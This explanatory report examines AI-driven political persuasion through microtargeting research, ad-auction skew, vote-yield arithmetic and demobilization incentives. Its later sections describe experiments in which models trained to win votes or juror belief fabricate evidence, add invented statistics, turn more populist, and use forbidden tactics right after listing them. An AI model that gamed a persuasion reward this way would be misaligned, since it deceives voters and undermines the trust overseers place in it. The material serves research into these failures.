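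Later studies applied the idea to politics. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) found in four studies that political ads tailored to people's personalities had a small but consistent persuasive advantage, and showed that a language model could automate the tailoring. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found in three more studies that the advantage remained even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

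These studies partly disagree with the null results because they measured different things. The 2017 experiments measured real purchases, but buying a product is a different decision from supporting a candidate. In the political studies, people rated how persuasive an ad seemed. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates that matching would persuade 2,490 more people per 100,000, but it counts someone as persuaded if they rate the ad above the midpoint of a five-point scale. A voter can find an ad persuasive without changing their opinion, so *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and change of opinion as separate outcomes. It describes the evidence on personalization as divided.

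A campaign chooses between a personalized message and its best generic one, so it needs to know how those two compare. Comparing matched messages with mismatched ones can overstate the benefit of personalization. In the table of bus and rent texts, a matched text beats a mismatched one by two points but beats the best single text by only one. In the GPT-4 experiment, messages based on accurate personal data did 1.7 points better than those based on false data and 1.4 points worse than generic ones, though neither difference was statistically significant.

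*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans debated either a person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, its odds of bringing participants closer to its side were 81% higher than those of a human opponent without it. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81% increase would raise a 50% chance to about 64%.) The advantage was less certain on topics people held strong opinions on.

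Because of a calculation error, the original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. *Author Correction*, published by Salvi and colleagues in September 2026, reports that the odds were 49% higher with personal information, with a plausible range from 3% lower to 128% higher. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that personalization helped, but with only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, it doesn't rule out a large benefit either.

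Researchers also disagree about which data to use. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that the GPT-4 messages failed because they relied on simple demographic facts instead of richer psychological ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that campaigns commonly use demographic data, while psychological profiles are much harder to get. They agreed that better data or models might produce gains they had not found.

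Campaign chatbots could make this answer out of date. IONCandidate already adds every exchange to a voter's file, and after ten texts a campaign might know what Mrs. Hale worries about, which is more useful than knowing her age. No experiment has yet shown how much a campaign gains by using that record in later messages. For now, the evidence gives Marsh more reason to test several strong messages and match them to one obvious characteristic than to write to each voter individually.

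### How advertising platforms choose the audience

Marsh decides who gets each text she sends to her list, but when she buys an online ad, the platform partly decides who sees it. Each time someone in her chosen audience opens the app, the platform runs an automatic auction among the ads that could appear. The highest bid doesn't necessarily win, because the platform also favors ads it predicts will be relevant to that person.

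In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of this on political ads by spending about $13,700 on Facebook. They ran one ad from Bernie Sanders's campaign, one from Donald Trump's and a neutral one encouraging people to vote. All three had the same budget and the same target audience of registered voters in North Carolina. Facebook did not report viewers' party, so the researchers built the audiences so that a viewer's region indicated their party.

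About 69% of the people who saw the Sanders ad were Democrats, compared with 47% for the neutral ad and 39% for the Trump ad. The skew disappeared when the researchers targeted people who had donated to campaigns, perhaps because Facebook had too little data on them to predict their interests.

Viewers' reactions were only part of the cause. In another test, the researchers ran ads that looked identical to users and took them to the same government page about registering to vote. But when Facebook's software checked the links, it received a Sanders page for one ad and a Trump page for another, and it delivered the ads to different audiences. Reaching the same number of conservatives cost 1.5 times as much with the supposed Sanders link as with the supposed Trump link.

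Paying more did not fully solve the problem. Ali and colleagues ran ads for a week and told Facebook to show them to each person only once, so it had to keep finding new viewers. Among users Facebook considered conservative, the Trump ad reached 21,792 people and the Sanders ad 17,964. Among those it considered liberal, the Sanders ad cost $21 per thousand people reached and the Trump ad more than $40. Overall, a campaign paid two to four times as much as its rival to reach users aligned with the rival.

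These ads were few and cheap, and Facebook has changed its advertising system since 2019, so their prices don't show what a campaign would pay now. But the way the auction works creates a problem for any vote-optimizing system. If reaching her opponent's supporters costs Marsh twice as much, an ad must have twice the effect on them to gain as much per dollar. A system with a fixed budget would tend to spend more on people who already agree with her, even if nobody told it to.

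The auction can also bias the system's experiments. Suppose Marsh runs the bus and rent ads with identical settings and the bus ad gets more clicks. It may be the better ad, or Facebook may have shown it to people who click more. The same doubt applies to other comparisons of ads on Facebook, including the 2017 personality experiments. Marsh could avoid the problem by randomly splitting her own voter list between the two ads and surveying people from both groups, including those who never saw an ad.

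Rules against narrow targeting don't remove the platform's influence. In 2019, Google announced limits on how precisely campaigns could target election ads, and the chair of the US Federal Election Commission urged platforms to adopt such limits so that "a broad public can hear the speech and respond". Ali and colleagues point out that an advertiser who chooses a broad audience may give the platform more say over who sees the ad. But the skew in their tests was smaller for larger audiences, so targeting a broad audience doesn't always make the group that sees the ad more one-sided.

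### Harms that don't require a large gain in persuasion

Targeted messages can make a candidate's promises contradict one another. Suppose the governor's budget has $50 million to spare, and Marsh's system promises the full amount both to villages for buses and to towns for rent support. Marsh can keep only one of these promises, even if the targeted texts are no more persuasive than a generic one. People in villages and towns are unlikely to compare their texts, so the contradiction may surface only after the election.

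A system could do this without anyone planning it. Matching messages to groups gains the most votes when the groups want different things, often because their interests conflict. A system rewarded for votes would therefore favor pairs of promises that are hard to keep together. Staff who approve messages one at a time could easily miss the conflict. Marsh could reduce the risk by giving the system a fixed list of commitments with their costs and having software check every message against it.

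Candidates can benefit from private messages without lying. Eldar and Hidir describe a model by the economist Maria Titova in which a candidate can send each voter only verifiable information about the candidate's platform. By telling left-wing and right-wing voters different parts of it, the candidate can win elections that would be unwinnable if everyone heard the same thing. Fact-checking would not prevent this, because every message is true. However, the candidate in the model knows exactly what each voter wants, which no real campaign does.

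Targeting also leaves people out. A system that sends messages where it expects the largest gain will skip safe supporters, people who rarely vote and those who are expensive to reach. Someone in all three groups might hear nothing from Marsh all campaign. Other voters may get messages meant to discourage them from voting, and *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* warns that studies of average effects can miss the effects on such groups.

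Targeting also gives campaigns a reason to infer things people have not told them. Salvi and colleagues note that AI can infer personal characteristics from likes, posts and photos, and *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* (2023) adds reading habits to the list. Conversations can reveal even more. If Mrs. Hale asks Marsh's assistant whether the late bus will stop at the dialysis clinic, the campaign may store a guess about her health or her son's. That guess can harm her even if it doesn't help win her vote. Someone could leak or sell it, and if it is wrong, she has no obvious way to find out and correct it.

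*Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* proposes a browser extension that would learn a user's personality and warn them about political ads that seem designed to exploit it. The extension would have to build the same kind of profile that the targeted ads rely on. Carrella and colleagues found that such warnings did not remove the ads' advantage.

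## From changed opinions to votes and turnout

A conversation that changes someone's mind in a survey gains a vote only if a campaign can start the same conversation with a real voter, the change lasts until election day and the voter casts a ballot. The campaign loses people at each step, and the losses multiply:

votes switched = texts sent × share who reply × share who change their stated vote × share of that change left on election day × share who vote

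### The Wisconsin texts as a calculation

Counts of the Wisconsin conversations differ. The figures from Defend Our Courts imply a reply rate of about 0.9%, but a higher count gives 21,316 conversations from 1,172,587 texts, or 1.8%. One person can have several conversations, which may explain part of the gap. The calculation here uses the higher count, which favors the AI.

Suppose the conversation led 2% of these people to vote for Chris Taylor instead of Maria Lazar. This assumed rate covers the last three steps of the formula. It gives 21,316 × 0.02, or about 426 switched votes, one for every 2,750 texts.

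Survey experiments make 2% plausible but don't confirm it. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after they talked to the pro-Harris AI. The share of Canadians who said they would vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after they talked to the standard pro-Poilievre AI. If half of such a change lasted until election day and 80% of the people voted, the American figure would shrink to 0.8%, or 179 votes in Wisconsin, and the Canadian one to 2.9%, or 614 votes. Half is a reasonable guess because about 40% of the effect remained after a month in the British experiments, and the Wisconsin conversations took place within three weeks, according to Deseret News.

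| Assumed share who switch | Votes switched | Change in Taylor's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 107 | 214 |
| 1% | 213 | 426 |
| 2% | 426 | 852 |
| 5% | 1,066 | 2,132 |
| 10% | 2,132 | 4,264 |

A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. A person who votes instead of staying home changes the lead by only one.

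### Close and lopsided races

In a lopsided race, changing these assumptions would not change the winner. Susan Crawford won Wisconsin's 2025 Supreme Court election by 1,301,137 votes to 1,062,330, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin Supreme Court*. Her lead of 238,807 votes was 280 times the 852 votes in the table. With 2% switching, the assistant could have decided that election only if the candidates had finished within 0.04 percentage points of each other.

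Some races are nearly that close. Jake Johnson won Minnesota's 1st Congressional District in November 2026 by 317 votes out of about 325,000, according to Inquisitr's *Jake Johnson defeats Brad Finstad, giving Democrats 260 House seats, AP projects* (2026). Suppose his opponent, Brad Finstad, had texted each of those 325,000 voters once and 1.8% had replied, producing about 5,900 conversations. If 2% of the people who replied had switched from Johnson to Finstad, Johnson's lead would have shrunk by 236 votes and he would still have won. If 3% had switched, it would have shrunk by 354 and he would have lost. At the lower Wisconsin reply rate of 0.9%, Johnson would have won at either switching rate.

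Smaller elections can be closer still. Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026) cited a Boston Globe finding that four members of the New Hampshire House had won by one vote. One voter switching sides would have reversed any of those results, but so could almost anything else a campaign did. Nobody knew beforehand which four seats would be so close, so a party that wanted to win such seats with AI texting would have to pay for it in every district that might be competitive.

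### What field experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to have used voting records to measure the effect of AI campaign conversations. The nearest tests used neutral chatbots and relied on people's own reports of their votes. Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave California voters either a chatbot called BallotBot or a traditional digital voter guide in the weeks around the November 2024 election. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions about the ballot measures, but it had no clear effect on whether or how they said they had voted.

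Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto's *A&S News*, describes three experiments with nearly 2,900 American voters under 35 who belonged to no party. Discussing the parties' positions with a chatbot improved their knowledge of the issues they cared about by roughly 13 percentage points, but had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. These chatbots were not meant to persuade anyone, so a campaign's chatbot might have a larger effect on votes.

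Researchers have much better evidence on ads and ordinary texts. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million online ad campaign against Donald Trump in 2020. Acronym, a left-leaning organization, ran it for eight months in five closely contested states. It targeted people it considered persuadable who paid little attention to politics or were unlikely to have a degree. The treatment group of about 1.7 million people saw an average of 754 ads each, or roughly three a day. Another 288,000 people formed the control group.

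The researchers then checked official records to see who had voted. On average, the ads lowered turnout by 0.06 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump. The 0.7-point gap between the two groups was barely statistically significant, with a plausible range from zero to 1.4.

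A gap of that size would yield few votes. About 440,000 people in each group got the ads, so the estimates imply about 1,800 more voters among the Biden leaners and 1,300 fewer among the Trump leaners. But these people only leaned toward a candidate. If each Biden leaner had a 65% chance of supporting Biden and a 35% chance of supporting Trump, each extra voter would add only 0.3 votes to Biden's expected lead. With those odds reversed for the Trump leaners, the two changes together would add about 900 votes to his lead across five states. The ads may also have changed how some people voted, which the records could not show.

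Texts that simply encourage people to vote have a small but reliable effect on turnout. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes an experiment, published in 2026, with about 7.1 million people during the 2018 midterms. Turnout was 0.25 percentage points higher among people who got texts from the nonprofit Vote.org than among those who got none, which amounts to one extra voter for every 400 people texted.

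The same effect on the Wisconsin list would produce about 2,930 extra voters, nearly seven times the 426 assumed switches. If they split evenly, Taylor's expected lead would not change. If 65% supported her, it would grow by about 880 votes, slightly more than the AI conversations would add with 2% switching. A plain reminder to likely supporters could therefore add as much to a candidate's lead as AI conversations with undecided voters, without requiring a language model.

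The effect might differ in another election. Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, argue that researchers comparing turnout experiments have paid too little attention to how prominent each election was. A reminder may matter less in a presidential race, when most people already know about the election.

Both large experiments also show a problem with using early voting as a reward. In the text experiment, messages that told people to vote early made them vote sooner but did not raise turnout. In the Acronym experiment, the gap between Biden and Trump leaners was larger in early voting (1.0 point) than in total turnout (0.7 points), so some of the early gain may have come from people who would have voted later anyway. If Ellen Marsh's system learned from daily lists of early voters, it would count these people as successes and keep sending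 texts that gained her no votes.

### Persuading people to act

AI can persuade people to act as well as to say they agree. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some participants talked to an AI about a real petition on a subject such as voting reform, facial recognition or child poverty. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

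People who wanted to sign had to enter their name and email address on a separate website, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

Different methods worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. In the second experiment, a prompt to supply facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting people to sign it. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, while helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2. A prompt that let the AI combine all the methods raised it by 23.7.

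Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the effects on opinion and on signing were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. With so few combinations, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. A campaign therefore cannot assume that the two effects go together, though they may be related.

Effects on opinions and actions may differ because they involve different people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the gain in signatures came mostly from people who already did. In Lin and colleagues' study of the US presidential race, the AIs similarly changed preferences mainly among the other candidate's supporters and raised the stated likelihood of voting among their own candidate's supporters. That increase was concentrated among people who were not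 already certain to vote. Among Harris supporters who had put their chance of voting below 100%, those who talked to the pro-Harris AI afterwards put it 5.2 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Trump AI. Among those already at 100%, the difference was 0.5 points.

Marsh's system would therefore need two rewards, one for changing opinions and one for increasing turnout. If it learned only from changes of opinion, it might send fact-filled arguments to supporters who already agreed with her but needed a plan for getting to the polls.

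Signing a petition is easier than voting, and people in these experiments could do it as soon as the conversation ended. A voter may have to act days later, when the conversation is no longer fresh. A donation experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests that this delay could matter. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. When participants got a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. For turnout, Marsh would do best to start conversations while the polls are open.

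### Reaching more people or persuading them better

Because the steps multiply, doubling the number of people who reply gains as many votes as doubling the effect of each conversation. Getting more people to reply is often easier. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that some online content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one.

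With the Wisconsin figures, a better model that raised the share of switchers from 2% to 3% would add 213 votes. A better opening text that raised the reply rate from 1.8% to 4.77%, the highest rate Subtext advertises for IONCandidate, would add 693. The second estimate assumes that the extra people who reply would be as open to persuasion as the first ones. They might be less open, since people who need more encouragement to reply may also care less about what they read.

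Cost comparisons also depend on reach. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study that estimated the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, but found that traditional methods currently scale better. A campaign can extend an ad's reach by buying more airtime, while a chatbot is limited to people who want to talk to it. In Wisconsin, at an assumed three cents per text, one switched vote would cost about $82 before any fee for the AI, or twice that with the lower reply rate.

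### How voters judge AI outreach

People's dislike of AI outreach could further reduce its reach. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a description of a campaign that wanted to talk to them about an issue they considered important. The description randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade people and whether it used a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

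In both countries, people found the AI version less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. They also trusted the organization behind it less and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. An open aim to persuade had similar effects, so a campaign chatbot has two disadvantages if it is presented openly as both AI and an attempt to persuade.

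The study did not find that AI consistently made people less willing to take part in the conversation. But participants were judging a description, and a person who says they would talk to a campaign may still ignore its text. Research cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so disclosure may also do little harm once a conversation starts.

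The larger risk for a campaign comes from the people who never reply. In Wisconsin, about 1.15 million texts led to no conversation. If annoyance had turned one in every 2,700 of those recipients against Taylor, that would have cancelled out all 426 assumed switches. Voters do find these texts annoying, as the woman in Cleveland told NPR, but no one has shown that the annoyance changes their votes. A system that measured only its conversations would miss such a loss. A randomized survey test could detect it, but only if the sample included people who never answered the text.

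### Discouraging the opponent's supporters

Persuasion and demobilization change the result by different amounts. Suppose Marsh and her opponent are tied at 500 votes each. The table shows how one voter's decision would affect four possible rewards.

| What changes | Result | Marsh's lead | Marsh's share of the vote | Marsh's own votes | Total turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent's voter switches to Marsh | 501–499 | +2 | +0.10 points | +1 | 0 |
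| An opponent's voter stays home | 500–499 | +1 | +0.05 points | 0 | −1 |
| A new supporter votes | 501–500 | +1 | +0.05 points | +1 | +1 |
| A new opponent votes | 500–501 | −1 | −0.05 points | 0 | +1 |

Persuading an opponent's voter to switch is worth twice as much as persuading that voter to stay home, but it may be more than twice as hard. If a thousand texts could produce either one switch or three abstentions, the switch would add two votes to Marsh's lead and the abstentions would add three. A system rewarded for her lead or her share of the vote would choose the abstentions. True criticism of the opponent might be enough to make some of his supporters lose interest, so the system would not need to lie about the date of the election.

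People have tried cruder methods. Before the 2024 presidential primaries, New Hampshire residents got automated phone calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to skip the Democratic primary, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. In October 2024, an unknown number of young people in Wisconsin received misleading texts about voting, according to The Daily Cardinal's *Young Wisconsin voters targeted in texting scam* (2024). Advocacy groups asked the state and federal justice departments to investigate. Neither outlet estimates how many people stayed home.

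Measured effects are scarce and researchers disagree about them. Aggarwal and colleagues review decades of conflicting studies on whether attack ads lower turnout. Some laboratory experiments found that such ads made people less likely to say they would vote, but a study of the 1990 Senate races linked negative campaigns to higher turnout. Aggarwal and colleagues' own result, the 0.3-point fall among Trump leaners, has a standard error of 0.3 points, so on its own it could easily be due to chance. Even if the fall was real, the ads may have convinced some people that Trump was a bad choice, or only made them less enthusiastic about voting for him.

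Acronym's campaign had small effects, even though it spent nearly 60 times as much as the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook ads. The researchers therefore concluded that the Russian ads could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to decide the 2016 election. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* gives more reason for concern about messages aimed at narrow groups.

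The AI conversations tested so far have not discouraged the other side's supporters from voting either. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, neither the pro-Trump nor the pro-Harris AI significantly changed how likely the opposing candidate's supporters said they were to vote. But the researchers had not told the AIs to discourage anyone from voting, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a system learned to do so.

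Rewarding total turnout would remove the incentive to demobilize, because every abstention would lower the score. A nonpartisan group such as Vote.org could use that reward. It would work badly for Marsh, because bringing 10,000 new voters to the polls would count as a success even if they favored her opponent 60% to 40% and put her 2,000 votes further behind.

Marsh's own vote count would be a better reward, because an opposing voter who stays home adds nothing to it. The disadvantage is that a voter who switches from her opponent and a new supporter each add one vote, so the system would treat them as equal, although the switch does twice as much for her lead.

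In surveys, the system would have to divide the number of people who plan to vote for Marsh by the number it had assigned to get the message, including those who say they will not vote. Many polls report a candidate's share among likely voters only. With that measure, an opponent's supporter who loses interest in voting is no longer counted and Marsh's share rises, so the system again has an incentive to demobilize the opponent's supporters.

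A campaign could also text some of the opponent's supporters and compare their turnout with that of a control group. But detecting a fall of 0.3 percentage points with 80% power would take about 436,000 people in each group, and most of the records would arrive after the election. For the same reasons, Marsh's system would struggle to learn from turnout records which messages kept people home. It could learn much faster from surveys asking people how likely they are to vote, so her staff should check whether those answers fall among her opponent's supporters.

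## What training for votes does to truthfulness and tone

A reward based only on votes does not depend on how the system won them. Suppose Ellen Marsh's system tests two texts about her opponent. One reads, "He voted to cut 14 late buses." The other falsely gives the number as 40. In a survey test, the true text raises Marsh's support by 2.0 points and the false one by 2.3, so the system keeps the false one.

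This can happen even if lies are no more persuasive than the truth in general, as the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest. A model can write both true and false messages, and the most effective one may still happen to be false. A system that keeps only the most effective messages will then keep the false one.

Repeated selection can turn a small advantage into a habit. Let *p* be the share of a model's drafts that contain a false claim, and *w* the chance that such a draft beats one without. If the system pairs drafts at random and trains the model to write like the winners, the share after one round is:

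new share = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w* = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(2*w* − 1)

The *p*² term covers pairs in which both drafts contain a false claim, and 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w* covers pairs in which only one does and that draft wins. If 5% of drafts contain a false claim and they beat drafts without one 60% of the time, the share rises to about 6% after one round and 25% after ten, provided the model copies the winners exactly. The share falls if *w* is below 50%, so training for votes could make a system more honest if voters reliably punished false claims. However, people who debated with an AI barely noticed which of its claims were inaccurate.

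### Candidates' speeches and simulated voters

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model learns from the votes of an audience played by AI. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the title to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the name of an ancient god associated with child sacrifice for competition that ends in a race to the bottom. El and Zou trained models to sell products, win elections and attract likes on social media. The election version worked like this:

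1. The model gets the biography of a real candidate for Congress and an instruction to write a one-paragraph speech that is as compelling as possible but faithful to the biography.
2. It writes two speeches for that candidate, each preceded by reasoning that the voters do not see.
3. Twenty simulated voters read both speeches, write down their thoughts and choose one. GPT-4o mini plays all 20.
4. The speech with more votes becomes a training example, and the researchers discard the other.

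They did this with 1,024 biographies and tested the trained models on another 1,024. They used two freely downloadable models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and trained each in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the winning speeches and the reasoning that preceded them. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what the voters thought of both speeches, so that it can learn which parts they liked. In each case, training reduces a number called the loss:

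rejection fine-tuning loss = −average of log π(winning speech | biography)

text feedback loss = rejection fine-tuning loss − λ × average of Σ log π(thoughts of voter *i* | biography, both speeches)

Here π(*x* | *y*) is the probability that the model writes *x* when given *y*. Raising the probability of the winning speech lowers the loss. The sum runs over the 20 voters, and λ sets how much their thoughts count (El and Zou set it to 1). Neither formula contains a term for accuracy. The only protection against false claims is the instruction to stay faithful to the biography.

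### Reading the headline figures

In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, El and Zou report that a 4.9% gain in vote share coincided with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. These three figures come from two different models, so they don't all describe the effects of the same training.

| Model and training | Votes won against its untrained version | Speeches flagged for disinformation | Speeches flagged for populism |
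|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.41% | 5.70% → 6.97% (+22.3%) | 26.69% → 30.01% (+12.5%) |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.04% | 5.70% → 7.23% (+26.8%) | 26.69% → 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.16% | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) | 23.02% → 24.45% (+6.2%) |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.87% | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8.5%) |

The 4.9-point gain came from Llama trained with text feedback, while the rises of 22.3% and 12.5% came from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.41 points. Combining these figures does not always exaggerate the harm, since disinformation rose slightly more (26.2%) in the Llama model that gained 4.9 points.

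The rises are also relative. "22.3% more disinformation" means the share of flagged speeches rose by 1.27 percentage points, from 5.70% to 6.97%, or about 13 more speeches out of 1,024. If the two sets of speeches were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The real uncertainty may be smaller because both sets covered the same candidates, and the share rose in all four comparisons. But "22.3%" suggests more precision than the experiment had. When El and Zou ran the same check on the untrained Qwen speeches three times, the results ranged from 5.27% to 6.25%.

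The largest rise in disinformation was in social media posts, where the share of Qwen's posts flagged rose from 1.66% to 4.79% after training with text feedback. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with the same training. A Language Log reader singled out the social media figures for their "spurious precision".

### What the experiment counted

GPT-4o classified a speech as containing disinformation if it included any number or statistic that was not in the instructions and biography given to the model writing it. This test flags correct crime rates as well as invented ones, and it would miss a false claim without a number, such as "my opponent closed the hospital". It is more accurate to say that training made the models slightly more likely to add numbers they had not been given.

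El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 20 election speeches and found that they agreed on 18. This agreement shows that GPT-4o usually applied the rule correctly, but not that the rule measures disinformation well.

The populism check tested for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". In one example, an untrained model described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it described the candidate as running against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". El and Zou count such language as a harm because it can oversimplify issues, erode trust in institutions and divide people, though many politicians would reply that they mean what they say. A fact-checker could not correct this change of tone, and a campaign's staff might not notice it if each speech sounded like something the candidate could have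 said.

The voters were film characters played by AI, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. In *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, the education company DeepLearning.AI called the use of so few simulated voters a significant limitation.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the country, to test how much the choice of audience mattered. The trained models won slightly more votes than before, and populist language rose by an average of 19.3%. The average change in disinformation was zero because one of the four models became 12.0% less likely to add numbers, while the others became 2.0% to 7.9% more likely. The evidence that training for votes sharpens the tone is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes speeches less truthful.

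The contest also differed from a real election. The voters' instructions described two candidates, but in training both speeches were about the same person, so party, record and policy could not decide the vote. The 4.9 points measure how much better one wording did than another, and Marsh could not expect the same gain against a real opponent.

People judged only the sales pitches. Thirty-eight participants compared product descriptions from Llama trained with text feedback against those from the untrained model, and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This is close to the result with simulated customers, so some of what the model learned appealed to people too. But nobody has tested the trained models' speeches on voters, and preferring one description of a watch is weak evidence of how someone would vote.

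Simulated voters may also poorly predict who would believe a false claim. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.43 between GPT-5.1's simulated belief in misinformation and real people's answers across three surveys. El and Zou note that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

Despite these weaknesses, the experiment shows that a campaign could train such a model with little computing power. Each training run took one or two hours on a single high-end graphics chip. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election speeches through OpenAI's own service, OpenAI's safety checks blocked the job, but nobody could block the training they ran on downloaded models.

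### Invented evidence at the Old Bailey

False claims in a campaign speech are hard to count because someone has to fact-check each one. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence. An AI prosecutor sees the list and tries to convince an AI juror that the defendant is guilty, so any witness, object or document in its argument that isn't on the list is invented.

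The prosecutor argues for three rounds, and after each one the juror states the probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is:

reward = juror's final probability − juror's starting probability + a small bonus for correct formatting

Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. They instructed the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. Half of the experiment used a neutral juror that started at 50%, and half used a stubborn one that started at 10%.

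Training made the models much more persuasive. Before training, the 4B model raised the stubborn juror's probability of guilt by 49 percentage points on average and the 8B model by 37. Afterward, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96%. Fabricated claims also rose, from about one per case to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained 4B model cited a handwritten note that was not in the evidence and a surveillance video from the pub, although video surveillance did not exist at the time.

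The 4B model fabricated evidence in 73% of cases after training against the neutral juror and in nearly all cases after training against the stubborn one. If the same pattern held in elections, a system trained to win over committed opponents would fabricate more evidence than one trained to persuade undecided voters.

After training, both models also fabricated substantially more on tasks that were not part of the training, and the 8B model fabricated more than twice as much as before. In these tasks, Wei and colleagues had the models play an estate agent persuading a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist persuading a patient to change their habits. A campaign that trains a model on one subject could therefore make it less reliable on others.

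To see what the reward favored, the researchers classified the tactics in 8,800 arguments. They treated 11 of 42 tactics as improper. Some of these distort the facts, for instance by inventing or misrepresenting evidence, and others are coercive, such as threatening the juror or dictating what to believe. The tactics most closely associated with a rise in the juror's belief included several improper ones and some legitimate ones, such as plain logical argument. This fits the argument about rewards that ignore honesty, because the reward did not single out dishonest tactics but gave the model no reason to avoid them.

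But the juror was unusually easy to deceive. It was told that the prosecutor might leave out evidence but that everything the prosecutor revealed would be true, so an invented note could persuade it as well as a real one. Voters do not assume that everything a campaign tells them is true, and they can hear from the other side, so the fourfold or sixfold increase in fabrications does not predict how much fabrication would increase in elections.

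### Deception or error

Wei and colleagues call a model's false claim deception if the model would label it false when asked, and hallucination if it would not. To tell the two apart, they collected fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each claim about the case was true.

Models from later in training accepted more fabrications as true, even when they judged the same claims. Yet the fabrications written later in training were easier to recognize. Models also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked the question on its own. Since the models sometimes mistook fabrications for the truth, some of what looked like lying was error.

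If Marsh asked the system to check its own texts, it would therefore miss some of the false ones, and it would miss more the longer it had trained. A separate model that has not learned from votes would be a better checker. A voter who reads that Marsh's opponent cut 40 buses is misled whichever kind of mistake produced the number.

### The remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which tactics to avoid. Wei and colleagues gave it definitions of the 31 acceptable tactics and the 11 improper ones, with strict instructions to use only the acceptable ones. Before reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of improper tactics per case by 6.2% for the 4B model and 13.8% for the 8B model. They also tried training the models first on 614 arguments free of improper tactics. When GPT-5.4-mini, a larger model, wrote those arguments, the reductions were 45.1% for the 4B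 model and 16.4% for the 8B model.

Most of this progress disappeared once the models trained on the juror's belief alone. The models sometimes listed the forbidden tactics correctly in their written reasoning, then immediately used them in the argument. El and Zou's instruction to stay faithful to the biography failed in a similar way, though the effect was much smaller.

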